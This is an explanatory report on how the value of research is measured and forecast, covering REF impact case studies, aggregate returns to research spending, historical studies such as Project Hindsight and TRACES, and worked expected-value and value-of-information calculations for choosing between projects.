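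For the 2029 round, the number of case studies that a unit (roughly a department) submits depends on how many researchers it has. A unit with 10 to 20 researchers submits two, and one with at least 170 submits eight or more. Units with fewer than 10 may now submit just one. REF 2029 has also dropped the minimum quality standard for the research itself, because it was burdensome and excluded valuable local work. If a researcher moves, the impact of her earlier work stays with the university where she did it. A university can resubmit a case from an earlier round if the impact has continued, and Roberts (2026) reports in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* that it no longer has to flag such cases. REF 2029 (2026) published this final guidance in November 2026, two years before the submission deadline.

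Impact counts for a quarter of the assessment, and a lot of money depends on it. Times Higher Education puts the research funding universities would receive between 2021 and 2028 at £15 billion. If a quarter of this followed the impact scores, the average case study in REF 2021 would have been worth about £550,000. Kerridge, in *Strong case study in a large submission could bring in £2 million*, gives a much higher figure for the best ones.

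Universities spent £141 million preparing their impact statements for REF 2021, or about £21,000 per case study, according to Times Higher Education. Its *REF 2014* puts the cost of the impact part of the 2014 round at £55 million, although the two estimates may not be comparable. UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published* puts the cost of the whole 2021 exercise at £471 million, or 3–4% of the funding allocated using its results. Project grants, for which researchers write many proposals that fail, cost proportionally more, at about 12%.

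The main weakness of the case studies as evidence is that universities choose them. Under REF 2029, universities submit their "strongest examples", which don't have to be representative. Suppose two departments each run 100 projects. In one, 50 projects change national policy. In the other, three do and the remaining 97 achieve nothing. Each department submits its best three and gets the same grade.

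Choosing the best cases makes some sense if impact is heavy-tailed, because a few projects may account for most of what a department achieved. A government can learn from the successes whether its money produced anything worthwhile, but not which kinds of project tend to succeed. NCCPE, a British centre that promotes public engagement, found that around half of the case studies in previous rounds featured engagement with the public. If half of the projects that universities left out featured it too, engagement made no difference to a project's chances, but if only a tenth did, it may have made a large difference. Nobody has collected the case studies of failures needed to find out.

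Universities also have a reason to choose impacts that are easy to document. NCCPE says some academics worry that the effects of public engagement are harder to demonstrate than economic ones. A university can document a new company through its accounts and employees, but the only evidence that a museum exhibition changed how visitors think about the slave trade may be a few survey forms.

Adding up the benefits across case studies can also overstate the total, because several universities may claim the same impact. If a treatment that saves 1,000 lives depended on discoveries from two universities, each can truthfully write that those lives would have been lost without its research. Adding the two claims gives 2,000 lives saved.

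### The average return to all research

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020) avoids the selection problem by comparing the cost of all research, including failed projects, with the growth of the whole economy.

Suppose a country has an income of $100 a year, spends 2.7% of it on research and grows by 1.8% a year, and all of that growth comes from research. If it does no research for one year, it saves $2.70 but misses $1.80 of growth. When research resumes, growth starts again from the lower level, so the country's income is at least $1.80 lower in every later year than it would have been.

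To compare this loss with the saving, we need a discount rate, which is the rate at which benefits count for less the further away they are. At 5% a year, $1.80 a year forever is worth 1.80 / 0.05, or $36 today. The country has given up $36 to save $2.70, so each dollar of research was worth about $13. As a formula:

benefit per dollar = (growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ (research spending as a share of income)

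= (0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 ≈ 13.3

This version holds the yearly loss at $1.80. If the economy keeps growing, the loss grows with it, so the divisor would be 3.2% (the discount rate minus the growth rate) instead of 5%, and the result would be about 21.

The calculation is attractive because it accounts for effects that are very hard to measure one by one. When a company invents a better phone, part of its profit comes from customers it took from a rival, which is no gain to society. If other companies copy the phone, society gains more than the inventor does. The growth of the whole economy already includes both effects.

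The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, though, and the biggest is that research causes all growth. Some growth comes from better schooling, or from workers getting better at their jobs with practice. Benefits also take time, because a discovery may need ten or twenty years to become a widely used product. And the 2.7% leaves out costs, such as the new factories and machines that companies must buy to use an invention. The table shows the effect of some illustrative changes to these assumptions.

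| Change in the assumptions | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.3 |
| Research causes only half of growth | $6.7 |
| Benefits start 10 years later | $8.2 |
| True costs are twice the recorded spending | $6.7 |
| All three | $2.0 |

Even with all three changes, research returns twice its cost. If everything else in the original calculation holds, research needs to cause only 7.5% of growth to break even.

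Some corrections would raise the figure. National income statistics don't fully count longer lives, or new products that are better than the old ones but cost the same. Jones and Summers test these and several other adjustments, and conclude that the benefits are many times the costs even under conservative assumptions. In its *Fact of the Week* (2021), ITIF, an American think tank that favours spending on innovation, summarises their results as $5 of benefit per dollar spent. An earlier ITIF note (2020) gives a range of $4 to $20, where the low end allows for new capital investment. It attributes these gains to government investment in innovation, but the calculation combines private and public research and can't separate their effects.

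It also works badly for a single country, because ideas cross borders. A country that spends 0.5% of its income on research and grows by 1.8% would get a ratio of 72, mostly because it uses what other countries discovered. The error is presumably smaller for the United States, which does much more of its own research. Americans' use of foreign ideas also has to be weighed against the benefits foreigners get from American ones.

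For public research alone, Cutler and Glaeser (2025) estimate in *Cutting the NIH* that cutting NIH's budget would cost about $8 trillion. If the cut saved $20 billion a year for 25 years, or $500 billion in total, each dollar saved would cost $16 in lost benefits. This is close to the 13 that Jones and Summers' formula gives, but the agreement means little because Cutler and Glaeser's estimate covers health and the formula covers income. Their estimate also depends on how many medical advances would have been lost without the money, which the *Science* study left unresolved. Cutler has received NIH grants, and both economists disclose that they have worked at universities that receive NIH funding.

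An average return of 13 could justify a larger research budget if the extra projects are about as good as existing ones. They may well be worse, since a sensible funder will already have paid for the best. The estimate of 2.3 patents per $10 million is more useful for deciding whether to increase the budget, because it measures the effect of additional money.

Neither figure helps much with choosing between projects. Suppose a funder pays for 100 projects at $1 million each and they produce $1.3 billion in benefits, of which $1.2 billion comes from one project. The average return is $13 per dollar spent, but the other 99 projects together returned about $1 per dollar. Every applicant for the next grant can truthfully cite the $13 average, so it doesn't help the funder choose between them.

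## Why the impact of research is hard to foresee

To find the one project in a hundred that matters, a funder has to predict whether the work will succeed, who will use it, when they will use it, and what else they will need. Errors in these predictions multiply. Suppose a finding helps patients only if the experiment works, a company notices the result, the company can turn it into a drug, and the drug proves safe. If each step has a 50% chance, the chance of all four is about 6%. A forecaster who puts each step at 70% will estimate 24%, which is almost four times too high.

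### Researchers don't know what they will find

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) examined how often promising findings in basic science lead to medical use. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, an article that questions the value of basic research on animals, reports that they followed up 101 "highly promising" papers published in leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983. Each paper stated that its finding could lead to a new treatment or way of preventing disease. By 2002, 27 of the findings had led to a published randomised trial, and 19 to a trial with a favourable result. Five had led to a licensed treatment, and doctors used only one of those widely.

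The authors' claims were therefore a poor guide to what would happen within twenty years. They may still have had some predictive value, but the study had no comparison group of papers that made no such claims. If one in a thousand of those papers led to a treatment, five in a hundred would be fifty times that rate.

Engineers working on much more specific problems also misjudge what they will need to find out. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), a US Department of Defense study, traced the research behind 20 weapon systems and other military equipment. In at least three cases, including the LANCE missile, development began after someone had wrongly assured the department that the necessary knowledge already existed. About 41% of the advances traced for LANCE came after development had started. The investigators blamed these mistakes on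 designers judging what is feasible by extrapolating from experience, which becomes a poorer guide as designs become more advanced.

Other experts may not be able to correct such errors. The Hindsight investigators looked at a sample of important scientific contributions from outside the group of recognised experts. In each case, the researcher's peers knew about the work but disagreed about whether the approach had merit, and the researcher had to move away and find new funding.

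### The use may be in another field

In January 1945, a BBC radio programme asked its panel, which included the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the chemist Michael Polanyi, what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither man could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation E = mc², as Polanyi (1962) recalls in *The Republic of Science*.

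By then, thousands of people had been working on the bomb in secret for more than two years, so anyone with the right information could easily have foreseen the use. Polanyi's point about Einstein is stronger. Einstein could not have had the bomb in mind when he began, because at least a dozen other major discoveries had to come first, most of them in a branch of physics that did not yet exist.

*The Translational Value of Preclinical Research* describes three lines of research on the retina that began as attempts to understand how biological pathways work. The researchers had no clinical use in mind, but all three lines later moved towards one. A reviewer asked to score the original proposals for their benefit to patients would have had little evidence to base a score on.

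### Recognition can take decades

A "Sleeping Beauty" is a paper that goes almost unnoticed for a long time and then suddenly attracts many citations. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) introduced the beauty coefficient to measure this. To calculate it, an analyst plots a paper's citations per year and draws a straight line from the point for its publication year to the peak. For each year up to the peak, the analyst divides the gap between the line and the actual number of citations by that number (or by 1 if there were none), then adds up the results.

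Suppose a paper has no citations until the fifth year after publication, when it gets 50. The line passes through 10, 20, 30 and 40 in the years between, and adding these gives a coefficient of 100. A paper whose citations rose by 10 each year, from 0 to 50, would have a coefficient of 0.

The papers with the highest coefficients tended to become important in a different discipline from the one in which they appeared. This suggests that recognition came late partly because the people who could use the work weren't reading the journals that published it. Researchers' models for forecasting citations could not predict this delayed recognition.

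Extreme cases are uncommon, though. Papers that attract many citations typically receive most of their credit within three to five years, according to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016). Anthony van Raan, who coined the term Sleeping Beauty, found in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) that a paper's chance of waking from a deep sleep falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer. A paper that nobody has cited for thirty years will usually remain obscure.

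Early citations can be a poor predictor of a paper's long-term impact, even when the paper isn't a Sleeping Beauty. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (2013) shows that papers with the same number of citations after five years can end up with very different totals. The journal is a poor predictor too, since papers from the same journal had anywhere from one citation to thousands a decade after publication.

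Inventors and researchers also notice papers at different times. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated two beauty coefficients for each of 852,919 papers, one from citations in other papers and one from citations in patents. The correlation between them was only 0.09, so how long other scientists took to pick up a paper barely predicts how long inventors took.

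### The value depends on what other people do

Polanyi compares science to a large jigsaw puzzle that many people assemble in sight of one another. Each time somebody fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. A piece may be useless until somebody else places the one beside it, and the person holding it can't know when that will happen.

The weapons that the Defense Department studied were combinations of this kind. The Hindsight report attributes the improvement in a typical system to 100 or more separate advances. Sherwin and Isenson's earlier *Science* article on the study, *Project Hindsight*, reports that only 10% of these advances existed when engineers designed the system's predecessor. An engineer who made one of the first advances would have had to guess at most of the others to know its value.

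Other people can also reduce a project's counterfactual impact, because a rival team may be about to publish the same result.

Luck also affects who gets noticed. *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* identifies three mechanisms, one of which is that a paper's chance of being cited again is proportional to the number of citations it already has. Suppose two equally good papers have one citation each, and the next 98 citations go to one or the other by this rule. There is about a 20% chance that one of them will end up with at least 90 of the 100 citations, and nobody could have predicted which one by reading them.

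### A scientist's best paper can come at any time

When impact is the product of many factors, a few projects will account for much of the total because they did well on nearly all of those factors. Statisticians often describe such cases with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of impact follows a bell curve. This is because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve.

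Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) found in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* that scientists don't get better at producing these exceptional papers as they gain experience. A scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any of the papers in her sequence. If she publishes 50 papers, the first has a 2% chance of being her most-cited, and so does the last. Young scientists write many of the famous papers largely because scientists publish more in some periods of their careers than in others.

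This finding concerns only timing. Sinatra and colleagues also found that some scientists' papers consistently tend to attract more citations than others'. A funder can therefore use an applicant's record to estimate roughly how many citations her next paper is likely to attract, but not to predict whether it will be her best.

The rule has at least one exception. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) tested it on American academics over the 11 years around their tenure date, comparing the position of each person's most-cited paper with what random reshuffling would produce. Its position was not random in this group, although it was in every comparison sample. Selection could explain part of this, because a university is more likely to grant tenure to someone who has just published a highly cited paper.

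### Can anyone aim research at useful results?

If uses are this hard to foresee, governments might do better to let scientists follow their curiosity. Abraham Flexner, a founder of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made the best-known case for this in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). He once asked George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman chose Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi's share in radio was "practically negligible" and credited Maxwell and Hertz, two physicists who had worked out the science without any interest in its use.

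Flexner admitted that giving scientists this freedom would "waste some precious dollars", in a passage quoted in Backreaction's *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (2012). His argument depends on how much money would be wasted. He chose examples in which curiosity had led to useful results, so they don't show how much other research led to nothing.

Polanyi was responding to people who wanted to plan science for social ends. Fehér names the physicist J. D. Bernal and other Marxists as his opponents. Polanyi called the practical benefits of science "doubly unpredictable", because scientists can foresee neither the next discovery nor what people will do with it. But he thought scientists could recognise promising people and subjects within science, and he wanted grants to follow their opinion. In this report's terms, he thought experts could foresee academic impact to some extent, but not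 societal impact.

Polanyi's evidence included an attempt at central planning he had joined. In 1945, the body that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. One of its recommendations concerned his own field, but nobody ever brought it to his attention at the University of Manchester. This is weak evidence that planning cannot work, because the committees could only make recommendations. Polanyi also left research in industrial and government laboratories, where planning was most common, out of his argument.

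Project Hindsight examined that kind of research. For each weapon system, a team of specialists listed the components that the previous system had lacked and traced them to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. They found 710 events, 61% of which had aimed at a requirement of a specific system. Pirtle and Moore, in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), recount that an early draft called the contribution of recent undirected research (work that expands knowledge without an assigned problem) "very small". The Defense Department rewrote the passage after federal science agencies expressed concern.

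The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's undirected research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. It covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique). Pirtle and Moore report that about 70% of the events behind them were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge.

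Hindsight and TRACES reached opposite answers partly because they covered different periods. Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War, or roughly the 20 years before the study, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. In Hindsight's own data, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon system, but some undirected research took 20 years or more, so much of it would have fallen outside the period Hindsight covered.

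The TRACES data show roughly how much the window matters. Pirtle and Moore report that 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. If 70 of 100 events were non-mission and the other 30 followed the mission-oriented timing, a study that looked back only 20 years would find 21 non-mission events and about 19 others. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to 53%, so the window explains a good part of the disagreement but not all.

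The choice of starting point probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Hindsight began with upgrades, such as the step from the Minuteman I missile to the Minuteman II, and counted only what was new. Both missiles depend on Newton's laws, so this method gives those laws no credit. TRACES began with inventions that were new in themselves, and included the science that had made them possible. A study that starts from weapons will also tend to find research that the military paid for.

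Pirtle and Moore defend Hindsight's window for this kind of system. The number of events fell off well before the 20-year limit, which suggests that a somewhat longer window would have added little. They regard the two studies as complementary, with undirected research mattering most when a technology is new and engineering mattering most afterwards. This seems right, but the studies also classified events differently. TRACES let each team classify its own events, and some that it called non-mission could have counted as technology under Hindsight's rules. The results also depend on how events are weighted, and one criticism of Hindsight, which Pirtle and Moore discuss, is that it gave the invention of the transistor no more weight than a minor component.

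In medicine, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps reached a conclusion closer to that of TRACES. They started from ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease, and in 1976 they reported that 41% of the articles essential to them described work that had no clinical aim when it was done. They classed 62% of the articles as basic research. At least 21% must therefore have been both basic and clinically motivated, so the share of credit that goes to curiosity depends on whether one counts all basic research or only work without a clinical aim.

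When Grant and colleagues repeated the study with a revised method based on citations, they found that only 2% to 21% of the research was basic. They called the original study "not repeatable, reliable, or valid" (quoted in *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*). Their lower figures may be partly due to the window problem, since authors rarely cite old discoveries that everyone in their field takes for granted.

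All of these studies start from successes, so, like the REF's impact case studies, they can't show how often each kind of project succeeds. If 70% of the useful events came from undirected research, and 90% of all projects were undirected, a directed project was almost four times as likely as an undirected one to produce a useful event. Studies that start from grants and work forwards are more informative. In one such study, Li, Azoulay and Sampat found that basic and applied NIH grants led to patents about equally often, which supports neither side.

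### What a weak prediction is worth

Funders have to choose between projects even if nobody can predict impact well, and a score only slightly better than guessing can be very useful. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that impact is lognormal and that the logarithm of impact has standard deviation σ. Reviewers give each project a score whose correlation with that logarithm is ρ. All projects cost the same, and the funder pays for the top tenth by score. The average impact of the funded projects, divided by the average for all projects, is

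gain = Φ(ρσ − 1.28) ÷ 0.1

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The threshold for the top tenth is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. If we weight each project by its impact, the bell curve of scores moves up by ρσ, because projects with more impact tend to have higher scores. Φ(ρσ − 1.28) is the share of this shifted curve above the threshold, which equals the share of all impact that comes from funded projects. We divide this by 0.1, the share of projects funded, to get the gain.

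The table uses σ = 1.5, so a project one standard deviation above the middle has about 4.5 times the impact of the middle project.

| Correlation ρ | Chance of picking the better of two projects | Average impact of funded projects, compared with all projects | Chance of funding a project from the best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 1.0 times | 10% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 2.0 times | 31% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 3.5 times | 65% |
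| 1 (perfect foresight) | 100% | 5.9 times | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the reviewers pick the lower-impact of two projects 40% of the time, but the funder still gets twice as much impact for its money as it would by drawing projects at random. Most of the reviewers' mistakes matter little because most projects have little impact. The gain comes from the few projects with very large impact, which are about three times as likely to be funded as in a random draw. If impact were spread more evenly, with σ = 0.5, the same reviewers would raise the average impact of funded projects by only about 30%.

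The gain shown in the table depends on the score predicting impact as well among the best projects as among the rest. If reviewers can spot a hopeless project but can't tell a good one from an outstanding one, the gain would be smaller. A correlation of 0.3 may also be too high, since studies of NIH grants disagree on whether reviewers' scores correlate with later citations at all.

Even at 0.3, the funder misses most of the best projects. The tenth it funds accounts for 20% of all impact, and the projects it rejects account for the other 80%. This happens because far more projects fall below the threshold than above it, and an outstanding project needs only a somewhat unlucky score to be rejected. A funder with 100 applications and money for ten would reject the best application about seven times out of ten.

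## Estimating the value of a project before it starts

Even a weak prediction can greatly improve a funder's choices. Asking directly how valuable a project will be tends to produce a vague answer. It is easier to estimate how likely the project is to work, who would use the result and how soon somebody else would produce it, and to multiply the estimates.

### Multiplying the chances

The product is an expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The procedure has six steps:

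1. Name the decision, or the later piece of research, that the result would change.
2. Estimate the chance that the project produces a result that could change it.
3. Estimate how much the change would be worth per year.
4. Estimate the chance that the people responsible act on the result.
5. Estimate how many years sooner the change would come because of the project.
6. Multiply the four estimates, compare the product with the project's cost, and vary each estimate to find out which matters most.

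For example, a team wants to test whether a phone call from a nurse, a week after patients leave hospital, keeps some of them from being readmitted. The result would change whether the local health service pays for such calls. The team guesses that it has a 30% chance of finding a clear benefit, that the calls would then be worth £4 million a year, and that the health service has a 50% chance of adopting them. It also guesses that somebody else would otherwise have shown the same thing three years later. The expected value is

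0.3 × £4 million × 0.5 × 3 = £1.8 million

At a cost of £600,000, the trial looks worthwhile. A finding that the calls don't help would add nothing to the trial's estimated value, because the health service doesn't pay for them now. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Low | Best guess | High | Value of project at low and high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clear benefit | 20% | 30% | 40% | £1.2 million to £2.4 million |
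| Value per year | £2 million | £4 million | £6 million | £0.9 million to £2.7 million |
| Chance of adoption | 25% | 50% | 75% | £0.9 million to £2.7 million |
| Years sooner | 0.5 | 3 | 10 | £0.3 million to £6 million |

The estimate depends most on how soon somebody else would have run the trial. The project is worth more than it costs at the low value of every other input, but it is worth only half its cost if a rival is six months behind, and it breaks even if the rival is a year behind. Before designing anything, the team should find out whether anyone else is planning a similar trial, which might take a few emails and a search of trial registries.

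The team's best guess is three years, but the project's expected value depends on the average. If half a year, three years and ten years are equally likely, the average is 4.5 years and the expected value is £2.7 million.

The record of similar projects is a useful check on a project's estimated probability of success. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed up promising findings and found that only about one in twenty led to a licensed treatment, so someone who gives a similar finding a 50% chance of the same needs a good reason.

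Multiplying averages also requires that the inputs are unrelated. finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, describes a case where they aren't. A coin toss decides which of two puzzles goes into a box. One pays $1,000 but is practically impossible to solve in an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivially easy. An hour's work on the puzzle in the box is worth less than $1, because you can only expect to solve the one that pays $1. But multiplying the average prize, about $500, by the average chance of success, about 50%, gives $250. Research problems may be similar, since people have probably already solved most of the easy, valuable ones. The remedy is to list the main scenarios, multiply within each one, and then average the results.

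### What a study is worth to a decision

When a study could favour either of two options, its value to the person choosing is how much better they can expect the decision to turn out if they see the study first. This is called the value of information.

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two programmes. Programme A is worth £10 million. Programme B is equally likely to work well, in which case it is worth £20 million, or not, in which case it is worth £4 million. B is worth £12 million on average, so a funder who has to choose now should choose B.

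If the funder could find out for certain how good B is, it would choose B half of the time and get 20, and choose A the other half and get 10, for an average of 15. That is 3 more than it can expect without the information, so no study of B can be worth more than 3.

A real study will sometimes be wrong. Suppose one gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether B is good or bad. If the result is favourable, B has an 80% chance of being worth 20 and is worth 16.8 on average, so the funder chooses B. If the result is unfavourable, B is worth only 7.2 on average, so the funder switches to A and gets 10. Each result is equally likely, so the average is 13.4. That is 1.4 more than the average of 12 from choosing B without a study, so the funder should pay no more than 1.4 for the study.

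A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing to this decision, because even after an unfavourable result B would be worth 10.4 on average, which is more than A. The funder would choose B whatever the study found, and would still get 12 on average. In this example, a study has to be right more than 62.5% of the time to change the choice. If A were worth only 3, even a perfect study would be useless, because B would be the better choice in either case.

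Delay can also erase the gain. If waiting for the 80% study makes the chosen programme worth a tenth less, the average falls from 13.4 to 12.06, barely better than choosing B at once.

A study may still be valuable to somebody else. In a comment on one attempt to value research, David Reinstein suggested measuring how much a paper improves funding and policy decisions, but noted that this would leave out the paper's effects on other researchers and on decision-makers who are harder to track. For basic research, those effects may account for most of the value.

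### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Some funders use a rougher method to compare whole problems, such as malaria and air pollution. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, divides the good done by an extra dollar or year of work into three factors. Importance, or scale, is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability, or solvability, is the fraction of the problem that doubling its resources would solve. Neglectedness is higher when fewer resources already go to the problem.

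Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, writes the factors in a form that makes it clear why they can be multiplied:

good done per extra pound = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra pounds)

The terms in the middle cancel. If solving a problem is worth £1 billion, people have spent £20 million on it so far, and doubling that would solve 10% of it, then an extra £1 million is a 5% increase in spending. It would solve roughly 0.5% of the problem, which is worth £5 million, or £5 per extra pound spent.

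This method estimates what an extra pound spent on a problem achieves on average, so a badly designed project gets the same score as a good one on the same problem. People also tend to define the problem inconsistently. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025) warns against using a broad definition to estimate importance and a narrow one to count existing spending. For example, someone might count every death from air pollution but only the budgets of air-pollution charities, leaving out what car makers and governments spend on cleaner engines.

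The factors can also be correlated. One commenter on Kwa's post had looked into helping people adapt to extreme heat, found no organisation working on it, and concluded that there was nowhere to send money. The lack of organisations made the problem both neglected and hard to make progress on. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* points out that there is no general limit on the size of the error such correlations can cause.

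Kwa argues that tractability varies much less than the other two factors. If doubling the resources spent on a problem gives a 10% chance of solving it, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance. Most solvable problems seem easier than that. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the first, and such opportunities are rare. Kwa therefore expects the tractability of most problems that people seriously consider to fall within a 100-fold range. Exceptions include problems that nobody knows how to start on, such as teleportation.

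### Problems of unknown difficulty

Kwa's argument assumes that each doubling of resources gives about the same chance of success. The reason to expect this comes from a series of articles that Owen Cotton-Barratt introduced in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014). He was interested in problems that need solving only once and whose difficulty people can't estimate even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor.

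Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the first article in the series, assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty D. Nothing happens until total spending reaches D, and then the problem is solved. If we have no idea of the order of magnitude of D, it is reasonable to treat each order of magnitude as equally likely. Suppose D lies somewhere between £1 million and £10 billion. That range covers four factors of ten, so each gets a 25% chance. Raising total spending from £1 million to £10 million gives a 25% chance of success, but the next 25% costs another £90 million, and the one after that £900 million. Each doubling adds 7.5 percentage points, whether it takes the total from £1 million to £2 million or from £1 billion to £2 billion. Economists call such returns logarithmic, because the chance of success grows with the logarithm of spending:

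chance of success by the time spending reaches z = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

Here x and y are the lowest and highest plausible difficulties. Once people have spent z without success, they can rule out every difficulty below z, and the chance that one more pound solves the problem is

1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ z))

If researchers have already spent £100 million on a problem and the highest plausible cost of solving it, y, is £10 billion, an extra £1 million has about a 0.2% chance of solving it. The value of y is a guess, but the estimate depends only on its logarithm, so raising y to £100 billion reduces the chance by only a third. If the problem may be impossible, we also multiply by the probability that it can be solved.

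The model is meant for people who know very little, and they should drop it when they know more. For example, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine when COVID-19 appeared, but increasing the budget from $1 million to $2 million would clearly not have solved the problem, because distributing doses to billions of people costs far more than that.

People go wrong if they replace the range of possible difficulties with a single number, as finm explains. Suppose the difficulty could be anything from £10 million to £1 billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely. If others will spend £90 million and we can add £20 million, our money makes the difference between failure and success only if the difficulty falls between £90 million and £110 million, which has about a 4% chance. With a single best guess of £100 million, our money would seem certain to make the difference. The error can also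 go the other way, as Cotton-Barratt noted in reply. With a best guess of £500 million, our £20 million would look useless, although it has the same 4% chance of making the difference.

He added that extra money often makes the solution come sooner, when the alternative is that others find it later. In another article in the series, Cotton-Barratt calculates the value of this. If a field spends $5 billion a year, one extra dollar brings the solution forward by a five-billionth of a year. After allowing for growth in the field's funding, he gets

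benefit per dollar = p × B ÷ (R × ln(y ÷ z))

B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. The three factors are importance (B), neglectedness (1 ÷ R) and tractability (p ÷ ln(y ÷ z)). For fusion, he assumes a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times what it is now. This gives an expected benefit of $22 for each extra dollar spent.

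Cotton-Barratt thinks the simplifications usually make the estimate wrong by no more than a factor of two or three, but the inputs are less certain than that. For example, if fusion were only slightly cheaper than solar power and worth $100 billion a year, the result would be $2.20. The formula also assumes that other funders don't respond to the extra money and that the benefit grows fast enough to cancel discounting.

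Returns also seem to be roughly logarithmic across whole research fields. Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries had grown linearly while resources had grown exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt says picking the easy problems first may not be the only cause. If returns are logarithmic, we can use past progress to estimate what more money would buy. For example, if spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in spending buys about 0.6 months.

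### Testing the riskiest steps first

The value of a project also depends on how soon the researcher discovers that it won't work. Many people start with the easy parts, then find that the hard part is impossible and have to throw the rest away.

Suppose a project has two steps, both of which must succeed. One takes a week and has a 50% chance of failing, and the other takes four weeks and has a 20% chance of failing. A researcher who does the short step first has a 50% chance of going on to the long one, so she expects to spend 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 weeks. In the other order, she expects to spend 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8 weeks. The project has a 40% chance of success either way. If she does many such projects in a row, doing the short step first lets her finish 60% more of them a year.

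The rule is to divide each step's chance of failure by the time it takes and start with the step that has the highest result. Here the short step has a 50% chance of failure per week and the long one 5%, so the short step comes first. Difficulty alone is a poor guide, because a tedious calculation may feel hard but be almost certain to work.

This assumes that the steps can be done in any order and that she learns whether a step has failed only after finishing it. She can often do better by looking for a quick test of each step before completing any of them. For example, a team that wants to use handwritten medical notes to predict which patients will get worse might plan to spend months building software that reads the handwriting, then build a model that makes the predictions. It could instead start by paying someone to type out 300 notes. If the model can't predict anything from perfect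 transcriptions, the team doesn't need the software.

A good approach can fail a test because the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who doesn't know whether a problem is easy or hard, and who can either continue with an existing approach or use resources to think of a new one. Their best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones, whereas if they knew the difficulty, they would never go back to an approach they had abandoned.

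The following invented numbers show why. Each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and an unsound approach never succeeds. Six months of work on a sound approach succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% if it is hard, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. After six months of failure with the first approach, the chance that it is sound falls to 33%. If three other approaches then also fail after six months each, the chance that the first is sound rises to 40%, although nobody has done more work on it. The later failures suggest that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem six months without success is only weak evidence against the approach.

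### Attempts to value real research

Few people have published estimates like these for actual projects. *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders* is one of the more detailed attempts. It comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable funders, and its method is close to the procedure above. It measures benefits in DALYs (disability-adjusted life years) averted, where one DALY is the loss of a year of healthy life.

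In a worked example from Rethink Priorities, a funder gives $1 million a year to programmes that avert a DALY for every $1,000. A research report might persuade it to switch to programmes that avert one for every $100, which would avert 9,000 more DALYs a year. Rethink Priorities assumes a 90% chance that the report recommends a change, a 30% chance that the funder follows it, and that the funder would otherwise have switched a year later. After small allowances for the risks of not finding a funder and of giving bad advice, the expected gain is 2,262 DALYs. The research costs about $115,000, or roughly $50 per DALY averted. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that its recommended charities avert a DALY for $50 to $100, so the research would be at least as good a use of money as donating to them.

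The conclusion depends heavily on the 30%, which is a guess. At 10%, the cost rises to about $150 per DALY. Small errors also matter. Another worked example lists the same staffing and salaries but puts the research cost at only $88,000, and gets $89 per DALY. At $115,000, the result would be about $115 per DALY, too high to compete with GiveWell's charities.

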